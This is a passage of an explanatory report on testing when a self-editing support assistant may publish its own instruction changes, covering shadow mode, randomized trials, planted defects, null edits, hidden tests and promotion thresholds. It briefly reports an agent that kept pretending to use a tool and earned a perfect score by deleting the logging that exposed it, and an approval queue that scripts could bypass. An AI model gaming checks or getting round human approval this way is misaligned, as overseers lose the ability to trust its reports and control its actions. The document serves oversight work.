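The rates behind that table of defaults come from other tools and other kinds of change, so a company should test a default on its own assistant before relying on it. The company can first record what the assistant would do, then compare advising with acting on one kind of change, release the better version in stages, and keep measuring afterwards. Edits to tone and layout are good to test first because they are frequent and a bad one does little harm.

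### Shadow mode

Shadow mode means running a system on live data and recording what it would do, without showing anyone the result or acting on it. Hospitals also call this a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that initially ran this way in the British health service. Radiologists could not see its output, and the team used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

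The company could run a hidden copy of the support assistant that receives real questions and applies every draft that passes the check. Customers would not see its answers, but staff would compare a sample of them with the live ones. The hidden run would give a rough idea of how many drafts to expect and what share are harmful. At Vanderbilt, Walsh and colleagues used a similar silent run to predict that their suicide-screening trial would have about 15 patients a week in each group, and used that figure to estimate how long the trial would take.

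Shadow mode can't show how the owner will respond to drafts. The hidden copy also drifts from the live assistant as its own edits build up, so staff should reset it regularly. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials vary hugely and lack clear guidelines, so the company has no standard method to copy. It should at least write down in advance which results would stop the project.

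### Randomizing drafts, customers or teams

In the simplest trial, every draft goes through the same automatic check. Software then randomly sends each passing draft either to the owner for approval or straight into the instructions. After two weeks, people who don't know which route a draft took judge whether it was good or harmful, and the company counts how many good and harmful drafts are live. The count has to include drafts the owner never opened, because delay is the main drawback of advising.

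The two groups of drafts are hard to separate because both edit the same file. If the assistant publishes "keep answers short" without asking, the owner may reject a similar draft as unnecessary, and customers will react to the combined edits from both groups. Medical researchers call this contamination. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, the plan for a study of antipsychotic prescribing, gives the example of a doctor who learns from an alert about one patient and then avoids the drug for patients in the group without alerts. Contamination usually makes a real effect look smaller.

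The company could instead run two copies of the assistant, one that advises and one that acts, and randomly assign customers to them. Separate instruction files are not enough if both copies learn from the same tickets. Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this problem symbiosis bias and confirmed it in a large live test where each system had trained on data its competitor generated. Giving each copy its own tickets reduces the bias, but each then learns from fewer conversations. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that complete separation is often infeasible.

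Randomizing whole teams, each with its own assistant and owner, avoids most of this. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a trial that randomized small groups of family doctors because doctors in the same practice share patients and read each other's notes. Another trial plan, *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, rejected randomizing patients partly because doctors might take a missing alert to mean that nothing was wrong, as some doctors at Vanderbilt may have done.

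Few companies have enough teams to randomize by team. Randomizing individual drafts is good enough for measuring uptake and delay, since both can be recorded for each draft. Measuring the effect on customers requires two separate copies of the tool.

### Sample sizes

The number of changes needed depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. To detect a difference between two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, each group needs roughly:

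*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

| What the trial compares | Rates | Needed in each group | Time at 40 drafts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 20% and 5% | About 75 | 4 weeks |
| Harmful changes | 2% and 1% | About 2,300 | Over two years |

The first row uses the rates that Walsh and colleagues planned for. They wrote that 75 patients per group would give 90% power, but the standard two-sided calculation gives about 80%, and 90% would take about 100. (The simple formula gives 72, slightly below more exact methods.)

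Randomizing by team raises the required sample sizes, because changes handled by the same owner tend to have similar outcomes. If each team contributes *m* changes and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the company must multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 changes per team and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 2,300 to about 4,500.

A company that counts harmful changes without making the comparison may feel safe too soon. The arithmetic of staged releases applies here too, and medical researchers simplify it to the rule of three: after *n* changes with no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or 1% after 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug studies. It also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm.

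### Planting bad changes

Harm is harder to measure than uptake. Planting changes that are known to be bad, and counting how many the check or the reviewer stops, is quicker than waiting for harmful proposals to turn up. If 2% of real proposals are harmful, a company would have to go through 3,000 to find 60 harmful ones, and somebody would have to recognize them. It can write 60 bad changes in a few days.

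Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, ran such a test on a system that writes its own tools for analysing X-ray data. Of 65 planted defects, the automatic checks stopped 18, and a review by a second AI model stopped 46 of the other 47. But the review also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. At that rate, it would block about 550 of every 950 good proposals. A planted set therefore needs good changes as well as bad ones, to measure how often the review rejects correct work.

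The company should decide how to score each planted change before anyone reviews it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, the researcher planted defects in 25 of 30 pull requests on separate copies of real projects and left five correct. For each defect, the researcher first wrote a test and confirmed that it detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original. Similarly, the company could plant a refund draft that wrongly gives resellers' customers 14 days, then test whether the version the owner approves still contains that claim.

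A small test set gives only a rough estimate of how many defects an audit catches. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports an audit that caught 10 of 12 planted defects, with a 95% interval from 55% to 95%. An expert needed about five minutes to check each pair of good and bad examples, or an hour in total. Catching 50 of 60 would give the same rate and narrow the interval to about 72% to 91%, but the checking would take roughly five hours.

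An automatic check can go through all 60 planted drafts in an afternoon. A person would notice so many errors, so the company can plant them only occasionally. If an owner reviews ten drafts a week and one in 20 is planted, the owner sees only 26 planted drafts a year. The company can combine results from several owners, but the combined figure may hide an owner who catches nothing.

Planting also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when 10% of the displays contained one. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those. When there were two possible target letters, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. An owner who often sees planted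 refund errors will probably get better at spotting refund errors, but may still miss a deleted safety warning.

For the same reason, a one-off test probably overstates how many errors the owner catches in an ordinary month. Planting errors continually solves that problem, and many countries already require something similar at airports. Security software adds stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, although unrealistic images could make this less effective (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

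Testing owners with planted drafts has ethical limits. A planted draft must never reach customers, so the approval screen should record the owner's decision and then discard the draft. Owners should know that some drafts are tests, though not which ones, and should be told immediately after each decision whether that draft was a test. Asking for consent before each test would reveal which drafts were tests. (Vanderbilt's ethics board similarly waived consent because the request itself might have prompted clinicians to assess the patient.) Airport screeners who score too low must retrain, but an owner who reviews drafts between other tasks should not be penalized for a poor score, because the screen or the workload may be at fault.

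Planted drafts can also show whether a rejection has any effect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes building a human approval queue and later finding that it could be bypassed, because some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. A company can test for this by rejecting a harmless planted draft in a test copy and checking that the instructions don't change.

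### Null edits

A null edit is a change that should have no effect, such as rewording a line without altering its meaning. The company runs it through the same tests as a real edit, and any gain or loss is noise. Rerunning the old version serves the same purpose.

*AskALCF* used this control to test new instructions meant to reduce unnecessary questions to users. The old instructions produced 145 clarifying questions in their first run and 128 in their second, and the new ones produced 101, the result described earlier. A comparison with the first run alone would have attributed 44 fewer questions to the edit instead of 27. This error is likely whenever a team picks cases because they went wrong, since some went wrong by bad luck and will improve without any repair.

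One null run is not enough. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an unchanged model twice on difficult mathematics problems. In the second test, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, each with only one correct answer in 128 attempts. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains, but across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, this stricter rule still reported false gains on 5.8% of such problems. The company could run 19 null edits, so that a real edit that does nothing would have only a one-in-20 chance of beating them all.

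Noise causes more damage when an assistant tests many edits on the same questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) let small models keep any change to their instructions that raised their score on 40 reused questions. When no real improvement was available, the models kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those showed no gain on 120 fresh questions. A stricter rule tested both versions of the instructions on the same questions, considered only the questions that exactly one version got right, and accepted almost no changes.

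Suppose that, on 300 past questions, a new instruction corrects 20 answers and spoils 12. The score rises by 2.7 percentage points, but if each of those 32 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, 20 or more would help about one time in nine. The edit may be good, but the company needs to test it on more questions to find out.

### Frozen references and hidden tests

Someone also has to establish which answers are right. For *AskALCF*, three scientists judged the causes of failure in a fixed sample of 150 answers, and a fourth settled disagreements. The team stored a digital fingerprint of the file to detect later changes. It also avoided splitting any conversation between the set used for improvements and the set used for the final test, so that near-copies of a question could not appear in both. The labels were still an imperfect reference because only one expert had labeled about two-thirds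 of the answers.

When the refund policy changes, a person, not the assistant, should issue a new version of the reference and keep the old one for comparison.

The final test should use questions that the assistant has never practised on. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports such a test of an agent that had edited itself using practice tasks. The researchers chose the measures in advance. On unseen tasks, the edited agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the unchanged one 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). The edit turned 15.5% of paired attempts from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure, so an edit that raises the overall success rate can still make many individual results worse.

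The assistant must not have access to the hidden questions or to the logs that produce the score. Zhou cites an agent whose score depended on how rarely it pretended to use a tool. The agent kept pretending but got a perfect score by removing the logging that revealed it.

### Moving between advising and acting

Little evidence shows what the limits should be. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that medical reviews widely recommend monitoring AI after release but do not fully specify the thresholds for action. Jarmak traces one proposed rule, promotion at about 95% unmodified approvals, to a single article with no measurement supporting the number.

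A precise threshold can also be a weaker test than it looks. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, would let a robot work with less supervision after 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in total. A robot that needed help at twice that rate would still pass about 41% of the time. The proposal says its numbers are not validated optima.

The limits below are also only starting points for edits to tone and layout, but the last column gives the chance of error each limit is based on.

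| Move | Condition | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| From advising to acting, if all three hold | No serious harm from 300 drafts that passed the check, including any the owner rejected | The true rate is probably below 1% |
| | The check stops at least 54 of 60 planted bad changes | The true catch rate is probably above 80% |
| | The edits together gain more on the hidden test than any of 19 null edits | Useless edits would do this one time in 20 |
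| From acting to advising, if any one holds | 1 change causes serious harm | The promise of no serious harm has failed |
| | 4 of the latest 50 changes need rollback | At a normal rate of 2%, this happens in about 2% of such batches; at 10%, in about 75% |
| | The check misses 5 of 20 new planted changes | A check that catches 90% would do this about 4% of the time |
| | 1 change of model or automatic check | The old results describe a different system |

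Drafts that the owner rejected count toward the first condition, because the owner will no longer be there to stop them. Staff can judge those drafts in shadow mode. The limit of 300 also depends on how much damage a harmful change does. If one harmful change cancels the benefit of *h* good ones, acting is better than making no changes only while the share of harmful changes is below 1 ÷ (1 + *h*). A record of 300 changes with no harmful ones therefore supports acting only if *h* is about 100 or less. If *h* is 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 changes with no harmful ones.

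Jarmak concludes that a company's own record can never justify granting more authority for some actions, because serious failures are too rare to measure. The refund line probably belongs in that group. Jarmak also recommends widening authority for only one kind of action at a time.

Giving the assistant more authority should work differently from taking it away. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent should gain authority only with a person's recorded approval but lose it automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) also proposes automatic demotion, for example when a model upgrade makes results worse. This suits the assistant because a mistaken demotion usually causes only some delay. After a promotion, the company can publish edits to a small share of customers first, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules, and apply the same limits at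 each stage.

### Signs that a default is failing

An approval rate near 100% can mean that the drafts are excellent or, as Weber and Taneja warn, that the reviewer has stopped checking. The company can test which is true by planting errors in some drafts. If the owner approves 99% of real drafts and catches most planted errors, the company may be wasting a careful person's time on changes that could go ahead after a check. If the owner approves the planted errors, the approval step offers little protection, and the company should redesign it or have someone else review the drafts.

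A growing queue of unread drafts means that the assistant proposes more than people can review. If 40 drafts arrive each week and the owner reviews 30, about 520 will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait about 17 weeks. The company can combine similar drafts, raise the standard for proposing one or add a reviewer. It should not let the assistant publish just because the queue is long, since the queue's length doesn't show whether the drafts are good.

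Rising rollbacks are a more direct warning. Jarmak argues that if unmodified approvals and rollbacks rise together, the company should not widen the tool's authority, because reviewers may be approving familiar-looking changes too quickly. To find unnoticed errors, someone could also read 20 randomly chosen live changes each month and compare the current instructions with a version from six months earlier on the frozen reference, which can reveal a slow decline like the one Tayebati and colleagues observed.
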